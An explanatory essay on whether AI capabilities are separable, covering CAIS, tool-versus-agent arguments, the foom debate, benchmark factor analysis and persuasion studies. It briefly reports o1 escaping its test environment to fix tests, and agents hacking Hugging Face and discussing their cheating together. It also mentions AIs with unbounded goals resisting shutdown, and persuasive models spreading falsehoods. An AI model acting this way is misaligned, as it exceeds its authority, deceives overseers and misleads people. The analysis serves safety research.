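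Unlike the basic argument, the prediction assumes that abilities will vary independently. That looks doubtful for hacking so far, because Astra is strong at hacking and also good enough at other things that some people called it AGI. The basic argument still holds, because a criminal who uses Astra to break into a hospital's computers gets no extra help from its skill at poetry.

In all the misuse cases, a person supplies whatever the AI lacks. The would-be poisoner chooses the target, buys the equipment and decides to carry on after a failed experiment. In a loss-of-control scenario nobody does this, so the AI has to do everything itself. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) breaks the case for such a scenario into four premises: people will build AIs more intelligent than humans, these AIs will act autonomously on large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with humanity's, and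 they will gain power and control as a result. A model that was superhuman only at biology would not come close to meeting these conditions.

This limit is real, but it isn't a sharp threshold at AGI. An AI would need fewer abilities of its own if someone deliberately released it and gave it servers and money. Several AIs could also make up for one another's weaknesses.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not be the single general agent that some writers expect, with all the abilities that loss of control requires. He described a world of "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The kind of agent that raises concerns about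 loss of control pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superb AI translator might need to know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would still only turn one text into another. Broad knowledge therefore doesn't require broad goals. In Drexler's picture, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of AI services, which includes the service of developing new ones. In the 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

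This picture also suggests a different way that AI might improve itself. Drexler argues that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of such tasks. Researchers would use better tools to build still better ones, without any single machine having to rewrite itself, and the resulting products could be stable. Drexler also separates learning from competence. People learn on the job, but a developer can train a system, freeze it and deploy copies that no longer learn. On this view, powerful services would exist before any powerful self-modifying agent did, and people could use them to defend against such an agent.

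Drexler did not think such a world would be safe, because services could help bad actors, create addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build. But the focus is less on what AI systems might choose to do and more on what people might do with them, as it is in most lists of dangerous capabilities.

Drexler's more recent writing develops the idea into a way of organising work. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which synthesises twenty-seven articles from two years of his newsletter AI Prospects, compares advanced AI to the institutions that send spacecraft to the Moon. Competing models would draft plans, and people would choose among them with advice from other models. Specialised systems would carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets and authority, while others watched for problems. Drexler accepts that a system with persistent, unbounded goals would tend to seek resources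 and resist shutdown, but thinks developers can get high capability without giving a system such goals. In January 2026, Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credited Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services.

The strongest objections concern efficiency. The economist Robin Hanson collected several in *How Lumpy AI Services?* on Overcoming Bias. Peter McCluskey imagined people dividing the search for a cancer cure into smaller goals and checking each one, which might delay the cure by hours to months compared with an agent working alone. Rohin Shah agreed that services would come first but expected a single agent to beat them at most tasks, because systems trained on a whole problem had tended to outperform those built from parts. Another critic argued that powerful services are hard to make safe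 individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Hanson found these objections hasty. Economists have long studied why some firms make things themselves and others buy them. Smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless there are special reasons to be big, such as a need for tight coordination. Hanson saw no reason to ignore this pattern when thinking about AI.

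Events since Drexler's report have partly supported both sides. The report came out shortly before GPT-2, one of the language models that made a single broad system look practical. In the 2023 forum discussion *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critic pointed out that the field had produced three big labs with three big models instead of a modular economy of services, and that every copy of ChatGPT had the same memories and much the same values. The other side answered that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and showed no sign of coordinating with its copies towards long-term goals. Both were largely right, but about different things, since GPT-4 could do a very wide range of tasks but did very little without being asked.

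### Whether tools turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the best-known reason to expect that those limits won't last. Gwern was answering Karnofsky's earlier proposal for "tool AI", which would find the best option and display it, as Google Maps does, and leave a person to decide whether to act.

One of Gwern's arguments is that relying on human decisions puts a firm at an economic disadvantage. If those decisions take up a share h of the time in a process, a faster AI can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can at most double its speed, so it will lose to a firm that removes people from the process. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where human players worked with engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007,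 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided who won.

The other argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think, and when to run an experiment or consult a database. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it covers only performance. A business might reasonably prefer a slightly worse system whose mistakes cost less, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move from tools to agents.

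Gwern's case is stronger against Karnofsky's tools than against Drexler's services, because Drexler always expected people to build agents for particular jobs. Drexler disagrees with the pessimists about whether an agent with a bounded job will stay within its bounds. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. It mentions OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

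The July 2026 incident poses a problem for Drexler's argument. He maintains in AI Prospects that bounded tasks don't lead a system to pursue power or resources, and that adversarial roles naturally disrupt collusion. But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had only a limited assignment, and they discussed their cheating with one another. Drexler could fairly reply that his design depends on rival systems set up to criticise and monitor, so a group of agents without them doesn't test it. But then a small task doesn't provide safety by itself, because someone has to enforce its boundary. Anthony Aguirre and Yoshua Bengio have proposed AI that developers would deliberately keep limited, and such systems would face the same competitive pressure that Gwern describes.

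*How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a forum essay, also lists when people would still want agents among the questions that Drexler leaves underexplored. This gap is significant because agency changes what a system's other abilities can do. A model that only answers questions may know how to plan and how to hack, but a person has to combine the two, whereas an agent can do so itself.

### One insight or many pieces

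A related dispute is about where general intelligence comes from. Since 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky have debated whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it surpassed the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. In Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a live debate in 2011, Hanson said the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If there are a few big insights, the team that finds the next one could gain an advantage in every field. Overcoming Bias' *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* calls such progress lumpy, and Hanson thinks it is rare, because most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements.

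Hanson reported that Yudkowsky's evidence included the common factor in human IQ scores and humans' complete dominance over chimpanzees. Hanson replied that mental abilities might correlate because of how people choose partners, because skills support one another, or because of general brain chemistry. None of these explanations requires a special design that clever people have and others lack. AI systems' scores can also rise together for ordinary reasons. Hanson credited humans' success over chimpanzees to culture, which brings only small benefits until a species has enough of it to accumulate what it learns.

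Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the game of Go gave his view some support. An earlier version of DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to predict good moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero needed only one network and reached superhuman strength after three days of playing itself. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on the post that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had similarly beaten many specialised programs with a simple, off-the-shelf design and a great deal of computing power.

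A 2023 review of the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, judged that Hanson's predictions had done a little better overall. Hanson had said that AI mostly advances when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously, and the review considered this perhaps the central trend of the previous dozen years. Commenters objected that Hanson had also admired Cyc, a project to enter knowledge into a computer by hand, which looks very unlike GPT-4. They disagreed about whether GPT-4 came from a hundred small improvements or from scaling up one simple idea.

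The simplicity of a method doesn't settle whether capabilities are separable. AlphaGo Zero had a simple design and could only play Go. A simple method may produce a narrow system or a broad one, depending on what the developer trains it on.

Ngo contrasts two routes to advanced AI. On the task-based route, developers train a system for each job, much as engineers had to design a separate appliance for each use of electricity. On the generalisation-based route, they train a system broadly, and it handles new tasks with little or no practice on them, as GPT-3 did. Ngo thought the second route would matter most for jobs such as running a company, where nobody can collect millions of practice examples.

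Task-based training makes abilities separable almost by design, since a developer who doesn't want a hacking system can choose not to train one. When broad training generalises, a model may gain abilities its developer didn't intend. Developers of today's leading models use both approaches, starting with broad training and then adding intensive practice in areas such as coding. They therefore control some of a model's abilities fairly directly and discover others by testing.

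### General ability from a group of narrower agents

Capabilities may also be spread across separate systems and combine when those systems work together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is AGI. In their example of a financial report, one agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

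Suppose, for illustration, that a job has four steps and each of four agents specialises in a different one, succeeding 95 percent of the time at its own step and 30 percent of the time at each of the others. If the steps are independent, one agent working alone finishes the job with probability 0.95 × 0.3³, or about 2.6 percent. A team in which each agent does its own step finishes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. If each of the three handovers between agents fails one time in ten, that falls to about 59 percent. Such failures are why Tomašev and colleagues think that shared standards for communication between agents may matter as much as better agents.

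They expect cost to push in this direction, because a business won't pay for the best model when a cheap specialist is good enough. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. People might also be part of the patchwork. The agents could set the objectives and hire humans for narrow jobs, such as physical work. This reverses the usual misuse case, in which a person has the goal and the AI supplies the missing skill.

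The hypothesis is less compelling if individual models become broad enough to do every step themselves. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a group may be copies of one model, in which case the group adds speed and scale more than new skills. But their warning applies even if a patchwork doesn't come first, because very capable models can still do things together that testers would not see when testing one copy.

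Some of their proposed safeguards keep abilities separate. For example, a firewall could stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that has access to data, so that the request had to go through a monitored gateway. The researchers think this could make a group of agents easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can inspect messages between agents more easily than the inner workings of one model. But these restrictions also make the system less useful, because the connections to the outside world that make it valuable are also ways for something to go wrong.

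A developer waiting for AGI could miss a patchwork of agents because each model would fall short of the threshold, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that there may be no clear moment of arrival. A developer with a list of dangerous capabilities could also miss the patchwork if it tested only its own models, one at a time. The agents might also belong to several companies, each of which had kept its own promises.

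Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the group instead. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that teams of agents can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents are settling into a stable, closely connected core. If the change is continuous, overseers would have to follow the trend as well as set a limit. A list of capabilities is easier to adapt to groups, because testers can ask a group of agents to break into a practice network without first deciding whether the group is AGI. But testers would find only the dangers they had thought to test for. Measuring how many kinds of task the group can handle might give some warning of dangers they had missed.

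## Whether capabilities rise together: the evidence from test scores

Developers usually publish a new model's scores on a range of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others, so a single number can summarise much of the difference between them. A model's score in mathematics, for example, is a good guide to its score in coding, which it would not be if capabilities varied independently. People disagree about why scores rise together. One underlying ability might drive them all, or developers might be improving many separate abilities at once. In the second case, a developer would have a better chance of holding back a dangerous ability while the rest improved.

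### The general factor and how researchers look for it

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked very different. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, produced this pattern. A general factor like *g* is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests, but it need not be a cause. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern, which is well established in people, from the still-disputed claim that one mental capacity produces it. Scores could also correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills.

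To look for a general factor in AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that they all vary by the same amount. Principal component analysis then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the first component has positive weights on every benchmark and accounts for most of the variation, it works like an overall grade.

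Suppose there are only two benchmarks and their scores correlate at 0.8. The first component is then in effect the average of the two scores, and it accounts for 90 percent of the variation. The second is the difference between them, which accounts for the other 10 percent. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. These were rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models' scores. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.73, the first principal component would account for (1 + 16 × 0.73) / 17, or about 75 percent, of the variation. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding (a median of 0.68), as between benchmarks of the same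 kind (0.79). Epoch's notes on its method mention 15 benchmarks, which would also give about 75 percent, and swap the 0.68 and 0.79, apparently by mistake.

Under the formula, the percentage also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every correlation were 0.5, the first component would account for about 63 percent of the variation with four benchmarks but only 51 percent with forty. Even if four benchmarks were completely uncorrelated, it would account for 25 percent.

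Some researchers use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variation specific to each test and measures only what the tests share. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that principal component analysis does not separate out quirks such as oddly worded instructions, so these can affect the estimate of a model's capability. The two methods can produce different percentages from the same scores.

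### How much one factor explains

An early large analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) covered 591 models and twelve tests. According to Krakauer, the leading factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75 percent across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first component accounted for 79 percent across 96 configurations of leading models and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one effort setting, so some of the 96 are near-duplicates. The equivalent figure for people is typically 40 to 60 percent.

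Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure, with the first component explaining about half the variation in scores. The analysis used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models. Any of these choices could have lowered the share. The benchmarks' weights on the component were still all positive and fairly even, as expected if it measures overall capability.

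Epoch also found a smaller second component, which was on the borderline of being distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at long practical tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. A developer's priorities apparently have a small effect on its models' scores.

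Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgement. They used a rule that keeps any factor that explains more variation than a single test does, together with a target for the total variation explained. Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor using a stricter rule, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than factors found in random data of the same size. The choice of rule does not fully explain the difference, because both rules give a single factor on Zhu's data. Maimon and colleagues also used a wider range of tasks, and they do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

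Zhu took a more practical approach, hiding one benchmark and predicting its scores from the others. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81 percent. This small improvement reversed when Zhu switched from linear methods to ones based on decision trees. The size of the errors may matter more for safety. Predictions from the average were typically off by almost half a standard deviation, so a model could be noticeably better at one kind of work than its overall score suggested. A developer that skipped a hacking test because a model's general score was unremarkable would risk missing that the model was unusually good at hacking.

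### How shared progress makes unrelated abilities look related

Two abilities can correlate strongly even if they have nothing to do with each other, provided that developers keep improving both. Suppose a model's chemistry score and hacking score each have two parts. One part depends only on the model's release date and is the same for both abilities. The other is independent, so knowing how a model beats the trend in chemistry is no help in guessing how it does in hacking. If v is the variance due to date and s is the independent variance, the correlation between the two scores is

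v / (v + s)

In a sample that covers many years, the date might contribute a variance of 9 and the independent part a variance of 1. The correlation is then 9/10, or 0.9. If the researcher uses models from a period one-sixth as long, the variance due to date falls by a factor of 36, to 0.25, and the correlation falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The correlation falls only because the choice of models has changed, since the abilities are as related as before.

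Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, two models that almost any test would rank in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability that different benchmarks can rank them differently.

Researchers can try to remove the trend by estimating the typical score for models of each date and analysing how far each model is above or below it. Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. In Zhu's analysis, the first factor's share of the variation shared by the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The estimated change is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. A large common factor remained in both analyses,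 so shared progress over time does not fully explain it.

The remaining factor could still come from model size rather than a single underlying ability. A small model released in the same week as a large one will probably be worse at nearly everything. Kearns studied 4,395 open models and concluded that the dominant factor in earlier analyses largely reflected model size. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers of the leading models mostly keep their sizes secret, so nobody can make the same adjustment for the models that matter most to safety.

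### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that models used to improve in step and have since begun to specialise. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, divided the models by release date, and analysed each period separately. On four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding, the results were:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
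|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer treats the last result only as a description of the four models, which are too few for the usual check against random data. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component has to account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. Reasoning models could plausibly have weakened the correlation between benchmark scores, because they work through a problem at length before answering, which helps most with hard mathematics and science.

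The fall between the first two periods has better support. When Krakauer added a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, the share fell from 92 to 77 percent, with seven models in each period. He considers this a real divergence, because the time trend has little effect on comparisons between models released within a few months of each other. But the first period was about twice as long as the second, so its models had more time to improve together. Some of the older benchmarks were also becoming too easy. Once most models score near the top, the small differences between them are largely noise, which also lowers the correlations.

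Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations are negative once he removes the general factor, which he takes as a sign that some skills come at the expense of others. Much of this result follows from the arithmetic, because subtracting something close to the average of five scores leaves remainders that must roughly cancel out. This pushes their average correlation towards −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The details may still mean something, since competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. But the negative average is not evidence that getting better at one thing makes models worse at another.

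Zhu's data are from July 2026, long after reasoning models became common, and they still show one dominant factor. Specialisation may have weakened the general factor for a while, but it has not removed it.

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can raise only that one ability, and raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the work.

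The history of AI has examples that fit each view. AlphaGo could only play Go, while early language models beat many specialised programs.

Several kinds of evidence could help to tell the two apart:

| Evidence | If the explanation is deep | If it is contingent |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual test that nobody trained for | The best general models lead here too | Their lead shrinks or disappears |
| Developers with different priorities | Their models have similar profiles | Their models have different strengths |
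| Extra training in one field | Other fields improve as well | Other fields barely change |
| Less spending on specialised data | Broad progress can continue | Neglected areas fall behind |

Epoch counts the second component as slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since a developer that expected all capabilities to improve together would have less reason to buy practice tasks for particular industries. But the spending doesn't settle the question, because practice in one industry could also help in others.

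An unusual benchmark would be a more direct test, but outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make surprising weaknesses look more common than they are.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave ten models adapted versions of tests that psychologists use on people. Overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, which fits the deep view. But scores on one test, a set of abstract picture puzzles, barely correlated with that average (0.09). People find the picture puzzles easier than the written versions, while the models generally did better with text. This fits the contingent view, though ten models is a very small sample, and the models may struggle more with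 seeing the puzzles than with reasoning about them.

Both views may be partly right, because developers combine broad training with separate work on particular fields. Training experiments are more likely than further statistics to show how much each contributes.

The contingent view is only modestly reassuring. Developers would have some choice about which abilities to build, but legitimate customers also value skill at finding software flaws or designing proteins. Even if the contingent view is right, Epoch expects capabilities to keep improving quite generally for as long as growth and investment continue. Models could therefore reach several dangerous-capability thresholds at around the same time, whether or not the contingent view is right.

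### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because the scores fit one dimension so well, Epoch combines them into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks, and most models have scores on only some of them. The method estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that have scores on several, and a model rates more highly if it does well on the harder ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic equation:

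expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, one that is one unit below should score 27 percent, and one that is two units above should score 88 percent. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These values are arbitrary, like the average of 100 on an IQ test.

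A safety threshold based on this index could miss some capabilities. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. The index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about hacking. Epoch built a separate cyber index with 34 additional benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in earlier cyber scores on an early version of that index, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. This jump doesn't show whether the model's other abilities improved by less.

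Epoch also has versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering, but comparing them can't show whether these abilities have improved at the same rate. Epoch scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the indices would appear to move together over the long run even if the abilities had not.

A single index also describes test-takers poorly when their strengths are opposite. Most people solve certain abstract puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. Researchers outside Epoch have built a four-axis version, with separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version predicts missing scores better than a single axis does. In August 2026 it placed the leading models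 above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below human experts on the puzzles.

The extra axes require more assumptions. Only 6 percent of the possible scores exist, so the researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as average people on every axis. Without such assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. Even with them, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. Four axes describe the scores better than one, but this is weak evidence that AI has four basic capabilities.

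### Why capability has no natural scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure shows how much more capable one model is than another. Test marks are not equal steps in ability the way degrees on a thermometer are equal steps in temperature. Someone who gets six out of ten maths questions right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it doesn't follow that they are 50 percent better. The scores rank the two people, but the size of the gap between them depends on which questions the examiner chose.

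Epoch AI says that a ten-point rise in its index should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that the size of each step comes from the S-shaped curve Epoch assumed, and that other curves fit the scores about as well. In the paper behind the index, a straight line with a floor and a ceiling explained 86.8 percent of the variation, against 86.4 percent for the S-shaped curve. Lewis accepts that a different curve would not change the broad picture much, and is more worried about the choice of benchmarks, because people design them to separate the models available at the time.

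This may have exaggerated an apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were the new models' strengths. The new benchmarks also separated models more sharply than the old ones had. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, and real acceleration would fit the same data.

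METR's time horizon, another popular measure, shows how much the choice of scale matters. It measures the length of tasks that a model completes with 50% success, based on how long they would take a person. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. If minutes measured capability directly, this 426-minute gain would exceed all previous progress in AI combined. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, so steady progress in ability would appear as exponential growth in minutes.

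Test scores have no natural scale, which limits what it can mean to say that capabilities rise together. Researchers can check whether the models that rank highest in biology also rank highest in hacking, because stretching either scale leaves the order unchanged. But they can't say that biology and hacking have improved by the same amount without choosing a unit for each. The percentages from factor analysis also depend on the scale. When Zhu replaced ordinary correlations with rank correlations, the first factor's share of the common variation rose from 74.5 to 94.5 percent for the same models and tests.

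Lewis recommends asking narrower questions where possible. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk can look at recorded attacks, insurance premiums, newly reported software flaws and tests of hacking skill. Each is an imperfect guide, but a regulator can respond to a rise in attacks without first deciding how much more capable AI has become in general.

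## Whether one capability can be raised or removed without the others

Benchmark scores can rise together because developers work on everything at once, so they can't show whether training in one ability affects another. Testing this requires changing one part of the training and keeping the rest the same. For example, a researcher can train two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy never sees papers about viruses. If that copy does worse at virology and equally well on the other tests, virology knowledge is separable in training from the other abilities tested, at least in models of that size.

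Training a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have mostly run these experiments on models far smaller than the leading ones. The public evidence about the largest models comes mainly from their developers' own statements.

### Gains that spread to other abilities

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares it with earlier models on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 real software flaws that have since been fixed. For each flaw, a model has two hours to write an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 15 times.

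Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities to general improvements, not to targeted training. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), calls the skill "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". (Agentic coding means working through a programming job over many steps with little supervision.) *Claude Project Glasswing*, a shorter Anthropic page on the programme, adds that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its vulnerabilities. The website Claw Times quotes the company's most explicit statement, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". The model's other scores rose too. Its system card, a document on its abilities and risks, reports a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks (Anthropic, 2026).

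Anthropic's account is good evidence that hacking skill can come with programming skill, but it is a developer's description, not a controlled comparison. It also doesn't show how much of the training was related to security. Ordinary programming practice includes tracking down bugs, so a model can get a lot of relevant experience without any exercises labelled as hacking. Writing an exploit is also a kind of programming, so the gain didn't have to spread very far. The account doesn't imply that better programming would make a model better at virology.

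Even within hacking, the gains may have been uneven. Epoch AI's June 2026 review found a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits but couldn't tell how much better it was at finding flaws. Companies using the model reported many more flaws, but they were also spending much more on looking for them, and earlier models were already good at finding them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

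Experiments with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers so that it gives similar ones more often, provide more direct evidence of spillover. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), researchers trained models on one type of puzzle and tested them on others. Training on logic improved performance on pattern-recognition tasks by 13.3 percent and on problems about networks of connected points by 9.1 percent. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8 percent, although the models remained poor at the games. The researchers suggest that games and algebra both require satisfying several constraints at once. Part of the gain may come from models learning to set out answers in the required format, which the training also rewarded.

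*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a similar result with a more practical skill. The researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters to run computer code while solving maths problems. It also got better at answering questions in physics, business, philosophy and biology. Maths problems can't have taught it facts about biology, so it was presumably making better use of what it already knew. The researchers likewise think the model carried over a way of using tools that doesn't depend on the subject.

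How far a gain in one capability spreads to others also depends on the training method. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) summarises work by Huan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on maths improved models in a wide range of other fields. Supervised fine-tuning on maths, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, had much more limited effects on other fields.

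Spillover can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models of three to eight billion parameters on either maths problems or ordinary chat requests. It scored their answers with either a program that checked correctness or a reward model, which is a second model trained to judge quality. Training on chat requests with the reward model improved maths and coding nearly as much as training on maths did. But models improved substantially at open-ended requests only when trained with the reward model, and they improved more when the training requests were also open-ended.

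The researchers describe their experiments as showing what reinforcement learning elicits from a model. If the model already had most of the mathematical ability, many kinds of training might bring it out. That would make the spillover less surprising and less informative about how models acquire abilities they don't yet have. The study did not cover long, multi-step tasks, which are the most relevant to Mythos Preview's hacking.

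### Persuasion and gains that stay local

Persuasion looks easier to raise by itself. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with an AI model for up to ten turns, and rated the statement again. In the treatment groups, the researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position. They then compared these groups' final opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

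Larger models were more persuasive, but other changes could matter as much or more:

| Change | Average effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Open models, with a reward model choosing their replies | +2.32 |
| Leading companies' models, with a reward model choosing their replies | +0.63 |
| Open models, trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26, not clearly different from zero |
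| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.43 |

If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 29 times as much computing power to gain 2.32 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.50 points, apparently because OpenAI had given them different post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text). That difference is slightly larger than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

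The reward model in these experiments was a version of GPT-4o that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model produced at least twelve possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a summary from the University of Oxford (2025), Hackenburg says that people can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. This slightly overstates the small model's own ability, since a large model chose among its replies.

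The reward model only chose between replies and didn't change the persuading model, so it can't have made that model any better at maths or hacking. The gain was therefore limited to persuasion, but the model could already write the more persuasive replies, so the experimenters had partly found a better way to elicit an existing ability. In the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI did change the model, but outsiders don't know what else the new training improved.

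The more persuasive systems also tended to be less accurate. They persuaded mainly by packing their replies with claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made more of their claims false. A developer using these methods might therefore make a model less truthful without meaning to.

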